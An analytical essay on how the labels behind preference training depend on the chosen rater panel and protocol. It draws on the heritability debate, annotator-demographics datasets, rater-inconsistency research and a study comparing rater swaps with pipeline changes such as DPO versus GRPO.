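Northcott makes a similar point with fictitious plants whose height depends on breed and fertiliser, with no interaction between the two. An analysis of variance gives fertiliser a score of 5,400 and breed 150, but a farmer with a limited budget may still do better to change the breed. Replacing an even mix of three breeds with only the best one adds 5 units of average height, while a modest improvement in the mix of fertilisers adds 3. But a larger improvement in fertiliser adds 7.5 units, while a partial change of breed adds 2.5. The better investment depends on which changes the farmer can make.

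### Can a local share still be causal?

Lewontin's critics mostly accept that heritability is local but argue that it can still be causal. Oftedal agrees with one of them, the philosopher Neven Sesardic, on this point. To make a causal claim about one setting, it is enough to show that a difference in one factor makes a difference to another in that setting. Lewontin also requires the factor to have similar effects in other relevant settings.

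Oftedal explains the disagreement with an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. When a computer operator presses a key and the cursor moves, the key press is the *triggering* cause, and the wiring and software are *structuring* causes, which people usually take for granted. Sesardic asks about the trigger while the background stays fixed, and Lewontin worries about what happens when the background changes. In an overseer swap, the panel is the trigger and the protocol is part of the background, while in a protocol swap these roles are reversed.

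Sesardic also claims that results should carry over to environments close to the original one, even without additivity. Oftedal is not convinced, because it is hard to tell which environments are close when a trait is complex, and a difference that looks small may have a large effect. The same may be true of protocols. In a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters relied on an AI assistant too much or more appropriately depending only on what it showed them, and many people would have called that change minor.

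*Heritability and Etiology* (Egeland, 2023) offers a more recent defence, arguing that a relationship can still be causal where researchers measured it, even if it fails to generalise. Egeland writes that people know eating sugar causes diabetes, although nobody has studied the link under every possible condition. Further studies, rather than philosophical argument, have to settle how far a heritability estimate generalises. He adds that people can know that a cause works without knowing how, as a child can learn that caffeine prevents drowsiness. But he claims only that heritability can provide *some* causal information, and he sets aside cases where interaction is large enough to obscure the main effects. The first table may be such a case, since the protocol's average effect of −5 describes neither panel.

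Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, starts from the interventionist account of causation, in which one variable causes another if changing only the first can change the second. In his terms, a causal relationship has low *invariance* if it breaks down for other values of the cause, and low *stability* if it breaks down when background conditions change. An overseer effect measured with panels of patients and retired physicians would have low invariance if it couldn't be used to predict the effect of a third panel. It would have low stability if it changed with the protocol, and the interaction between overseers and protocol measures that change.

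Bourrat's example shows how local these measures are. He imagines four genotypes that affect the risk of skin cancer and measures their influence in bits, a unit of information. In one population, all the genotypes present carry the same risk, so their influence is zero. In another, which also includes a riskier genotype, their influence is about 0.92 bits, even though each genotype's risk is the same in both populations. Bourrat concludes that both figures describe something causal, provided that people say which population they come from. He argues that if locality ruled out causation, it would also rule out most causal claims in biology, psychology and the social sciences.

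Most philosophers of biology still side with Lewontin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry reports a consensus that heritability analyses are misleading about the genetic causes of human traits. Sesardic, Bourrat and a few others dissent. Freese complained in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation* (2006) that some researchers still overlooked several of Lewontin's correct points three decades later.

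Experiments on overseers avoid one of the main difficulties in that debate, that genes and environments often go together. Egeland retells a thought experiment by Christopher Jencks about a society that bars red-haired children from school. Genes for red hair would predict low test scores there, but discrimination would be the reason. Something similar could happen in a company that gives whole cases to its doctors and fragments to everyone else. If its records contain only patients working under decomposition, with a score of 60, and physicians judging whole answers, with a score of 40, the 20-point gap could be due to the panel, the protocol or both. An experimenter can separate these effects with a crossed design, in which the members of each panel are randomly assigned to protocols.

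In such an experiment, the defenders are right that an overseer effect is causal, because the experimenter changed only the overseers. Lewontin is still right that the overseer share cannot be carried over to other panels or protocols. A claim such as "71% of the variation comes from the overseers" therefore makes sense only with the list of panels and protocols behind it, and the table of scores is more informative than the percentage.

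### When the rule for combining ratings reverses the result

Even within one experiment, the direction of an overseer effect can depend on how the protocol combines the raters' scores. Suppose three raters in one group score a piece of advice 1, 1 and 5, on a scale from 1 ("certainly wait") to 5 ("certainly tell the patient"), and three raters in another group all score it 2. If the protocol uses the most common score in each group, replacing the first group with the second raises the result from 1 to 2. If it uses the mean, the same replacement lowers the result from 2.33 to 2.

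The rule for combining answers is part of the protocol, so this is an interaction like the one in the first table, except that here the overseer effect changes sign. Under a third rule, each rater votes to tell or to wait, with scores below 3 counted as votes to wait. Both groups then decide to wait, so the overseer effect disappears.

The rules disagree because they treat the rater who gave a 5 differently. With the mean, one strong opinion can outweigh two opposing ones, while a majority vote counts only which side each rater is on. The mean also depends on how the designer numbered the scale. If "certainly tell the patient" had been a 3 instead of a 5, with the other scores unchanged, the first group's mean would have been 1.67, below the second group's. Which group favours disclosure more therefore depends partly on how much weight a minority's strong opinion should get, and nobody can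 revisit that choice if the dataset keeps only the combined scores.

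## How much do preference labels depend on who gives them?

Two people may label the same answer differently because they come from groups with different outlooks, or because they differ as individuals. One of them may also give the same answer a different label next week. Replacing the panel changes the groups and the individuals, but the new raters may be just as inconsistent as the old ones. A developer who treats every disagreement as a difference in values will therefore overestimate the effect of replacing the panel.

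### Differences between groups

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people recruited to match the US population in sex, age and race. Some rated how offensive Reddit comments were or how polite emails were. Others rewrote emails to be more polite or answered questions about a passage.

For the offensiveness task, 262 people each rated 50 comments from 1 to 5. Pei and Jurgens used a regression to estimate how much demographic groups differed in their ratings of the same comments. Black raters scored comments about 0.29 points higher than White raters, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them about 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Ratings did not differ significantly between women and men or between education levels. Overall agreement was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect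 agreement.

Some of these differences may reflect how people use rating scales rather than their opinions. Black raters also tended to rate the same emails as more polite. A 5 meant "very offensive" on one scale and "very polite" on the other, so they gave higher numbers on both, which could partly reflect a habit of using the upper end. Ability also matters. On the reading questions, which have correct answers, people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than people with only a high school education on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy.

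The regression allows for differences between comments but, as Pei and Jurgens describe it, not between individual raters. An unusually severe rater's 50 ratings therefore count as 50 separate pieces of evidence about their age group. The age results are uneven enough that a few such raters may have skewed them. Raters in their late fifties scored comments almost exactly as the youngest group did, those aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher, and those over 65 only 0.12 points higher.

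A group of raters can differ sharply from others even when demographics explain little of the variation in a dataset. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analyses judgments of whether tweets were sexist and attributes 92% of the variance to differences between the tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and unexplained error. Yet raters from Africa had only 0.06 times the comparison group's odds of calling a tweet sexist. If the comparison group labelled a tweet sexist half the time, African raters would do so about 6% of the time. The 92% is also a poor guide to how labels would change if one panel of raters replaced another, because both panels would judge the same tweets.

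*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives a cleaner comparison between groups. The dataset contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part, 123 US raters each judged all 350 conversations, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. Because everyone saw every conversation, differences between groups cannot come from which conversations they rated. Aroyo and colleagues recruited for a balance of age and race, and ended with 21 to 25 raters in each of the four main racial groups. The other part has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India. Each rater judged only some conversations, but every conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, compared with three to five in most annotation projects.

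Before analysing the 350 conversations, Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They then compared how much the members of each racial group agreed with one another, and the result depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most on inter-rater reliability, which usually discounts agreement expected by chance, while White raters had the largest fraction choosing their group's most popular answer. The two measures can give different results because raters in a group that calls nearly everything safe will often agree, even if they disagree about which conversations are unsafe.

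In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied what different groups of raters mean by the scores they give on a scale from 0 to 4. They compared each group's scores in two ways with a reference that marks each item as safe or unsafe.

- Does each step up the scale make it more likely that the reference calls the item unsafe?
- Do unsafe items usually get higher scores than safe ones?

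A group can do well on the second and badly on the first. Suppose that, by the reference, 5% of the items a group scores 0 are unsafe, 30% at each of the scores 1, 2 and 3, and 90% at 4. The group separates the extremes well, but the items it scores 3 are no more likely to be unsafe than those it scores 1. A reward model that treated the steps from 1 to 3 as increasing harm would learn a distinction that, by this reference, the raters never made.

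Mishra and colleagues applied these measures to ratings of AI-generated images by groups that combined ethnicity, age and gender. When the reference was experts following written guidelines, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters did worst on the step-by-step measure but about as well as others at separating unsafe from safe. Groups of Black raters did worst on both measures when the reference was all the other raters. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may have covered the concerns of historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's judgment did. In another dataset, of 107,620 comments rated for toxicity, groups aged 18 to 24 tracked the crowd's ratings most closely, possibly because they knew the slang of the websites the comments came from.

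The choice of reference is part of the protocol. If a developer kept only the raters who respond well to severity, that choice would determine whether the filter, applied to the image data, removed mostly Latinx and East Asian raters or mostly Black raters. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups.

### Differences between individuals

If group membership explained most disagreement, knowing a stranger's age, gender, race and education should help predict their ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with 147,297 annotations by 2,614 people, including POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings and the ratings of the 350 DICES conversations. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how a particular person rated a particular text. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the rater's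 four demographic attributes, an arbitrary number identifying the rater, or both.

When the test used new texts but familiar raters, the demographic attributes improved predictions, and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding the attributes to the number gave almost no further improvement. When the test used raters the model had never seen, neither helped noticeably. An identifying number can't help with a new rater, but the attributes should if the model has learned how they relate to ratings.

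To explain the difference, Orlikowski and colleagues compared people who had a unique combination of attributes with people who shared a common one. Knowing the attributes helped the model predict ratings mainly for people with unique combinations. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, her profile identifies her. The model can then learn how she rates from her other ratings without learning anything about Hispanic women, people in their forties or graduates.

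This doesn't show that groups have the same average views. A model can fail to learn a small difference, and the test scored predictions of individual ratings rather than group averages. All the raters were in the United States, and the datasets shared only four attributes. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which demographics predicted ratings better than ID numbers did, and another in which task-related attitudes mattered more than demographics.

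A real difference between groups can explain little of the variation between individuals. In POPQUORN, the gap between Black and White raters was 0.29 points. Suppose that individual raters' average severity has a standard deviation of 0.7 points within each group. With equal numbers from each group, race would account for only 4% of the variation between raters. Two panels of 100 people from the same group would typically differ by about 0.1 points by chance, so the gap of 0.29 would stand out. Two panels of five would typically differ by about 0.44 points, which is more than the gap between the groups.

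Swapping five raters from one group for five from another is therefore mostly a swap of individuals. To attribute the result to the groups, the experimenter needs many raters from each, or several panels from the same group to measure how much such panels differ from one another. Recruiting raters by their measured opinions may also help. Swapping panels that disagree about disclosing uncertain diagnoses should produce a clearer effect than swapping panels that differ only in age and race, and the experimenter would know which difference the swap was testing.

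An annotator's habits can be hard to see in a single annotation but are clearer across many. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four people who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each choice in writing. With much of the content from the sentences themselves removed, a classifier could identify who wrote a single annotation about 57% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Given the average of 50 annotations by one person, it was right 96% of the time.

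Chen and colleagues tested whether these habits were specific to each annotator by shuffling the names among the four explanations for each item 5,000 times. The real differences in style were well above those the shuffles produced. The annotators also used the labels differently, with one choosing "neutral" more than the others. But some of what identified them was style, such as the length of their explanations, which need not reflect their values. Style matters for Chen and colleagues' goal of training language models to imitate particular raters, but an experimenter interested in values would want to know whether the labels are as stable as the style.

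### Inconsistency within one person

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels express no stable preference. They use data from PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. In PRISM they found 44 cases where a person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

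Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater probably had no preference to report. They classified another 14 as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. For instance, one rater scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These classifications rest on the researchers' reading of each case. The researchers also selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the sample doesn't show how common inconsistency is.

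Ghafouri and colleagues counted how often people gave similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms this happened in 36% of cases, but four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that should affect the score. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 and the other asked about teenagers aged 14 to 16. For the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 29% of the scores were more than 15 points apart. The figure for PRISM is less certain, because the main analysis gives 20% while a robustness check with the same similarity threshold and a much larger pool of pairs gives 55%.

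Wording alone sometimes changed the panel's average rating. Two of the equivalent prompts asked, in different technical language, for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and their average harm ratings were 80 and 65. Within each of the other two equivalent pairs, the averages differed by about a point or less. Anyone who compares two panels on differently worded cases could mistake a 15-point gap like this one for an effect of the overseers.

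#### The inconsistency ratio

Ghafouri and colleagues also devised a measure that does not need repeated questions. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater $a$ and theme $t$ with at least five rated prompts, the inconsistency ratio is

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\right]}.$$

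The ratio is the variance of the rater's scores within the theme divided by the average variance in random sets of the same size from all of that rater's scores. If someone's scores have a variance of 300 within the privacy theme and 600 in random sets, the ratio is 0.5. Ghafouri and colleagues take a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

The ratio can mislead because prompts within a theme differ. A rater who always follows the patient's wishes would score "tell her now" high for a woman who asked for all her results and low for one who asked not to hear them. The rater's scores on disclosure would vary widely, so she would look inconsistent by this ratio even though she applied one principle throughout. A rater who gave every prompt in the theme 100 without reading it would have a ratio of zero.

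Ghafouri and colleagues then split the PluriHarms raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The paper's summary describes this gap as the shift from filtering out inconsistent raters, but if the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

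They also report that filtering changes the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The 18.6% could be 17 of about 91 prompts, or both counts together, 28 of about 150. In the second case, filtering out the less consistent raters would by itself change about 11% of labels. Even random halves of a panel would disagree on some borderline prompts, so either percentage should be compared with the share of labels that a random split would change.

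Demographics explained almost none of the differences in the ratio. In Ghafouri and colleagues' model, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance that demographics and other traits left unexplained, and differences between raters accounted for only about 11%. So developers probably can't avoid inconsistency by recruiting different kinds of people. Filtering raters by the ratio would still change whose views count, because the raters it keeps see more harm. A filter intended as quality control would therefore also be an overseer swap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the reward models trained on the remaining labels.

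### Separating the sources of variation

*Generalisability theory* is a statistical method for estimating how much of the variation in a set of ratings comes from each source, and how many raters and items are needed for a reliable result. It extends the analysis of variance by treating the raters as a sample from a larger population. Researchers can then ask whether a conclusion would hold with other raters, which is also what an overseer swap tests.

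Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, applied it to their own benchmark. Eight AI systems summarised 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three people rated from 1 to 5 how well the emojis captured each sentence's emotion. Each person rated every summary, giving 6,960 ratings. Leaving aside the average differences between the systems, the variance in the ratings divided as follows.

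| Source | Share | What it means here |
|---|---:|---|
| Rater | 29.1% | Some people give higher scores to everything |
| Sentence by rater | 22.9% | People disagree about particular sentences |
| Sentence | 7.3% | Some sentences get higher scores from everyone |
| Interactions with the system | 8.1% | A system does better with some raters or some sentences |
| Residual | 32.6% | Everything else, including inconsistency |

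These figures come from only three raters, whose average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Removing the most generous rater would cut the variance between the averages by more than 80%. The 29.1% therefore shows that these three people used the scale very differently, but it is a poor estimate of how much raters differ in general. The task was also unusually subjective, and the raters agreed barely more often than chance would predict.

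The small panel also affected the benchmark's conclusions. An ordinary analysis, which tests whether the result would hold for other sentences, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of systems. When Sadab and Sakhawat tested whether it would hold for other raters, none of the 28 differences was significant. Removing one rater changed the winner in two cases out of three, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last, partly because the raters differed in how much they liked long answers. They also differed on emojis. Each extra one raised one rater's score by about a third of a point and had no clear effect on another's.

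The *generalisability coefficient* measures how reliably a set of ratings ranks the systems, from 0 to 1:

$$G = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{sr}^2}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma_{ps}^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_{psr}^2}{n_p n_r}}.$$

Here $n_r$ is the number of raters, $n_p$ is the number of sentences, and $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems. The term $\sigma_{sr}^2$ measures how much the raters disagree about which systems are better, $\sigma_{ps}^2$ measures how much the systems' relative performance changes from sentence to sentence, and $\sigma_{psr}^2$ is the residual. Adding sentences shrinks only the last two terms in the denominator. The term for disagreement about systems shrinks only with more raters, so three people could not produce a reliable ranking even with 500,000 sentences.

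The benchmark's coefficient was 0.336. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that reaching 0.8, a common standard, would take 27 raters. That may be too few, because the calculation treats the observed differences between systems as real, and rater disagreement alone could have produced differences that large.

A generous rater adds the same amount to both scores in a pair, so this 29.1% of the variance would largely disappear if people compared answers instead of scoring them. But it would matter a great deal if the protocol labelled every answer above 3 as acceptable. Disagreement about which answer is better would remain in comparisons, and a reward model trained on another panel's choices would reflect it. A developer can therefore reduce one kind of overseer effect by changing the protocol, even if nobody's opinion of the answers changes.

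Nobody rated the same system's emojis for the same sentence twice, so even this fully crossed design cannot separate a person's inconsistency from a stable reaction to that combination. Both end up in the residual, and separating them requires asking people to rate the same items again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items in between so that people don't simply remember their first answer. In their example, 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250.

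## How does a trained model change when its raters or its training pipeline are swapped?

Differences between raters may not survive training, because a model that learns from thousands of ratings will average out much of any one person's inconsistency and may also average out the opinions of a small group. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested which differences remain by training copies of the same models on different groups' ratings. They also kept the raters the same while changing the rating scale, the handling of disagreement and the training method, so the study includes both overseer swaps and protocol swaps.

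The researchers recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany, and asked each to judge five responses from an "uncensored" chatbot, one without the usual safety filtering. The chatbot answered prompts that touched on gender, many of them from collections designed to provoke harmful or biased answers. To vary the responses, the researchers sometimes told it to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

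Raters used a five-point scale to say how much they agreed that each of 1,761 responses was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotypically biased and helpful. Each response had about three raters, which gave 5,475 ratings of each quality and 27,375 in total.

In about 85% of cases, a response's raters did not all give it the same rating. Raters also judged 21% of the responses they called emotionally aware to be toxic. One response answered an angry prompt about a child's killer with a violent revenge fantasy. A rater could reasonably find it toxic and still think it recognised the user's anger.

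### How the groups' ratings differed

Ali and colleagues estimated the differences between groups with a regression that accounts for how severely each participant rates, which Pei and Jurgens's apparently did not. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times women's, which they describe as men rating responses 18% less toxic. If women called a response toxic 30% of the time, men would do so about 26% of the time.

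For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 1.27 times as high for conservatives as for liberals, and 1.44 times as high for Black raters as for White raters. If liberals and White raters called half of the responses emotionally aware, conservatives would do so for about 56% and Black raters for about 59%. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

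### Training models on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then trained models on the contrasts where the ratings had already differed: gender for toxicity, and politics and ethnicity for emotional awareness. Two groups chosen at random would probably show smaller effects. Both groups in a contrast contributed the same number of ratings. The researchers used DPO, which needs pairs of answers, so they treated the response that participants rated higher as preferred and the lower-rated one as rejected.

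The researchers repeated each contrast with seven starting models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the outputs for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1. Two human experts scored 50 outputs by the same criteria and agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85% of the time.

Averaged over the seven models, training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, or about five more emotionally aware outputs per hundred. Models trained on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black raters' feedback. All three differences were statistically significant, so at least some of the differences between rater groups carried over into the trained models.

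The agreement between seven models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all seven comparisons use the same women's ratings and the same men's ratings. If those women were unusually strict, every comparison would reflect it. The result is fairly good evidence that these two datasets have different effects, but another sample of women and men might produce a different gap. The sample of Black raters was especially small, at 138 people, who could have supplied only about 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

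The groups also rated partly different responses. Participants drew theirs at random from a shared pool of 1,761, so the material did not differ systematically between groups. But with 690 ratings per group, only about a third of the responses one group rated would also appear in the other's set, so some of the gap could come from chance differences in content.

Swapping the raters led to measurable differences only in the quality they had rated. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and models trained on different groups' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity.

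### Why lenient raters may train a lower-scoring model

In all three contrasts, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Women rated more responses as toxic than men did, and the models trained on their ratings were less toxic. Conservative and Black raters gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it.

Ali and colleagues say that the groups differ fundamentally in how they evaluate harm and emotional quality, but they do not test how these differences lead to the scores, so the explanation that follows is an interpretation.

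If a whole group of raters scores generously, the trained model should not change, because the generosity cancels out when DPO compares two answers. Suppose a patient writes that she is frightened about her scan and gets one warm reply and one curt one. A strict group might score them 4 and 2 for emotional awareness and a lenient group 5 and 3, but both groups prefer the warm reply.

Leniency matters when it makes a group rate different replies the same. If a group gives both the warm and the curt reply a 5, the model cannot learn from those ratings that warmth is better. Leniency also matters when some members are much more lenient than others. Each participant saw only five responses, so the two ratings behind most training pairs probably came from different people. A lenient person's 4 for the curt reply could then exceed a strict person's 3 for the warm one, and the model would wrongly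 learn to prefer the curt reply.

Alternatively, the groups may mean different things by emotional awareness. If one group values frank advice more than sympathetic phrases, its model will learn to be frank. GPT-4o-mini applies a single definition to every model and might give the frank one a lower score, even if the people who trained it would have been pleased with it.

An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by asking members of both groups to score both models. Both groups should prefer the stricter group's model if leniency only weakened the training, but each should prefer its own group's model if the groups disagree about what emotional awareness is. For toxicity, agreement among women and among men was the same, at 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so noisier ratings among men probably don't explain the gap.

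### Changing the pipeline instead

In the other experiments, the researchers pooled everyone's ratings and varied how they used them. In the reference version, they kept every toxicity rating on the five-point scale and trained with DPO, which lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models. The table compares the size of each swap's effect, with the less toxic version first in each row.

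| What changed | Less toxic version | More toxic version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Raters | Women | Men | 0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five-point | Binary | 0.044 |
| Handling of disagreement | Every rating kept | Majority vote | 0.084 |
| Quality that people rated | Toxicity | Emotional awareness | 0.097 |
| Training method | DPO | GRPO | 0.139 |

#### The rating scale

Ali and colleagues took five-point ratings and merged them afterwards, first into "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", and then into a binary version without the neutral ratings. Nobody in the study answered a yes-or-no question. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two.

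The comparison shows what a developer loses by discarding detail from existing ratings. The binary version contains fewer ratings and treats mild and strong ratings of toxicity the same. People given only two options from the start might think about the question differently, and Ali and colleagues recommend collecting ratings on each scale directly.

#### The handling of disagreement

Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, and averaging the ratings of each response lowered it by 0.229. Majority voting lowered it by 0.158, and using one person's rating lowered it by 0.146. When the researchers kept only responses on which all raters agreed, toxicity fell by 0.039. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

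These conditions had different amounts of data. Ali and colleagues say that requiring full agreement leaves fewer examples, but they don't give a count. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, so only around 260 of the 1,761 responses could have met that requirement. A model trained on so few examples would probably have improved less even if the disagreements had been pure noise.

Majority voting probably did poorly mainly because three people with five options often choose three different ones. If they rate a response 1, 2 and 5, there is no majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. The result must often have been one rater's label picked by chance, which would explain why majority voting did hardly better than using a single person's rating. With only two options, three raters always produce a majority, so the method might work better on a binary scale. Majority voting also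 reduces the data from about three labels per response to one, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because averaging does the same and did almost as well as keeping every label.

#### What "53%" and "22%" mean

The paper's summary reports that preserving disagreement achieved "roughly 53% greater toxicity reduction" than majority voting, and that five-point scales achieved about 22% more than binary ones. These figures compare one reduction with another:

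$$\frac{0.242-0.158}{0.158} \approx 53\%, \qquad \frac{0.242-0.198}{0.198} \approx 22\%.$$

On the 0-to-1 toxicity scale, the differences are 0.084 and 0.044. A relative figure can also be very large when the weaker method has almost no effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about six times as much as requiring full agreement, mainly because requiring full agreement barely reduced it.

#### The question that people answered

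Ali and colleagues had the same people rate the same responses for toxicity and for emotional awareness, so only the question changed. They present this as a comparison of training objectives, but it is also one of the cleanest protocol swaps in the study. Toxicity fell by 0.243 in models trained on the toxicity ratings and by about 0.146 in models trained on the emotional awareness ratings.

Training on ratings of emotional awareness produced more than half the reduction in toxicity that training on toxicity ratings did. It raised emotional awareness by 0.083, compared with 0.068 for training on toxicity ratings, which was not a significant difference. Training on both sets of ratings together lowered toxicity by 0.159, about a third less than training on toxicity ratings alone.

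#### The training method

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer $i$ gets a numerical reward $r_i$, and the method compares it with the rewards of the other answers in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely. Ali and colleagues converted ratings into rewards, so a response earned 1.0 if a rater strongly disagreed that it was toxic, 0.5 if the rater was neutral and 0 if the rater strongly agreed. They trained with both DPO and GRPO on the combined ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020, a difference of 0.139.

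There are reasons to doubt that this reflects a general difference between the methods. Under GRPO the model keeps writing new answers, which no participant had rated. Ali and colleagues base the reward on a human rating, so they needed some way to carry existing ratings over to the new answers. If every answer in a group received the original response's rating, every reward would equal the group average and the model would learn nothing.

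Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects such as mathematics and history, also suggest that GRPO hardly changed the models. On 1,000 questions, all seven GRPO versions scored within 0.2 percentage points of the untrained originals, while the scores of DPO versions trained on the same ratings moved by up to 2.2 points. The 0.139 gap may therefore come from comparing ordinary training with very weak training, and other GRPO settings might close much of it.

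### Do technical choices matter more than raters?

Ali and colleagues write that technical choices yield "even stronger effects" than the choice of raters. In their summary of the evidence, they report rater effects in percentage points but technical effects as percentages or multiples, which makes the contrast look larger than it is. In the same units, every technical swap in the table still has a larger effect on toxicity than swapping women raters for men. However, the effect of changing the rating scale is only 0.009 larger, which is too small a difference to rank the two.

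The ranking also depends on which alternatives one compares. Averaging the ratings instead of keeping every one makes a difference of 0.013, which is less than the 0.035 from replacing women with men. Requiring full agreement instead of keeping every rating makes a difference of 0.203. The size of the overseer effect likewise depends on which panels are compared. Women and men overlap a great deal in their opinions, so two panels chosen for their opposing attitudes to gender would probably train models that differ by more than 0.035. Lewontin made the same point about locality in discussing IQ.

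The claim is harder to defend for emotional awareness. When both methods used the combined ratings, DPO raised it by 0.084 and GRPO by 0.029. That gap of 0.055 is only slightly larger than the gap of 0.049 between models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised it by 0.083, so the political gap is more than half as large as that gain.

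The study's design may also have limited the raters' influence. Ali and colleagues had decided in advance that the models should become less toxic and more emotionally aware. Raters could influence what counted as toxic, but they could not ask for more toxicity or say that something else was more important. In the doctor case, this would be like asking patients and retired physicians which replies disclose the most, then training the model to disclose more whether or not they thought it should. The two panels would produce similar models even if they disagreed completely about whether to disclose.

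Most of the technical changes affected how strongly the models moved in a direction the researchers had already chosen. A rule that discards most of the data weakens every rater's influence but doesn't necessarily favour anyone's values. Replacing the raters could move a model in the opposite direction if they were free to say what they wanted. Comparing the sizes of these effects is therefore not enough to tell a developer whose values a model reflects.

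The choice between DPO and GRPO, like the starting model, affects what the system learns from the judgments after people have made them, so it isn't strictly part of the protocol either. Without it, the largest remaining protocol effect in the table is 0.097, a little under three times the effect of replacing women with men.

### The missing combinations

Ali and colleagues say their study "jointly varies" the raters and the technical design, but each experiment changed only one factor, so the study does not estimate how the two interact. They compared women with men only when using the five-point scale, keeping every rating and training with DPO. They compared scales, rules for disagreement and training methods only with everyone's ratings pooled. They never trained one model on women's binary ratings and another on men's, so their results don't show whether the gap of 0.035 would shrink,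 grow or change direction on the binary scale.

The effects of the raters and the pipeline could well interact. The binary version discards neutral ratings, so a group that often chooses "neutral" loses more of its data than one that rarely does. Two groups with equally strong opinions could then have unequal influence on their models just because one chooses "neutral" more often.

Ali and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could fill in some of the missing cells without recruiting more raters. Crossing two groups with two scales would need four training sets, or 28 training runs with the same seven models. Crossing gender with majority voting would be harder, because there are only about three raters per response and roughly equal numbers of women and men. The average response therefore has only one or two ratings from women, too few for a meaningful vote.

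### Do raters' other opinions reach the model?

Two researchers ran a small experiment to test whether raters' opinions reach a model even on topics the raters are never asked to judge. They used DPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with only half a billion parameters, on the preferences of people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Each copy learned from about 600 pairs of answers. The preferences came from PRISM, and the researchers left out conversations that its organisers had steered towards values or controversy.

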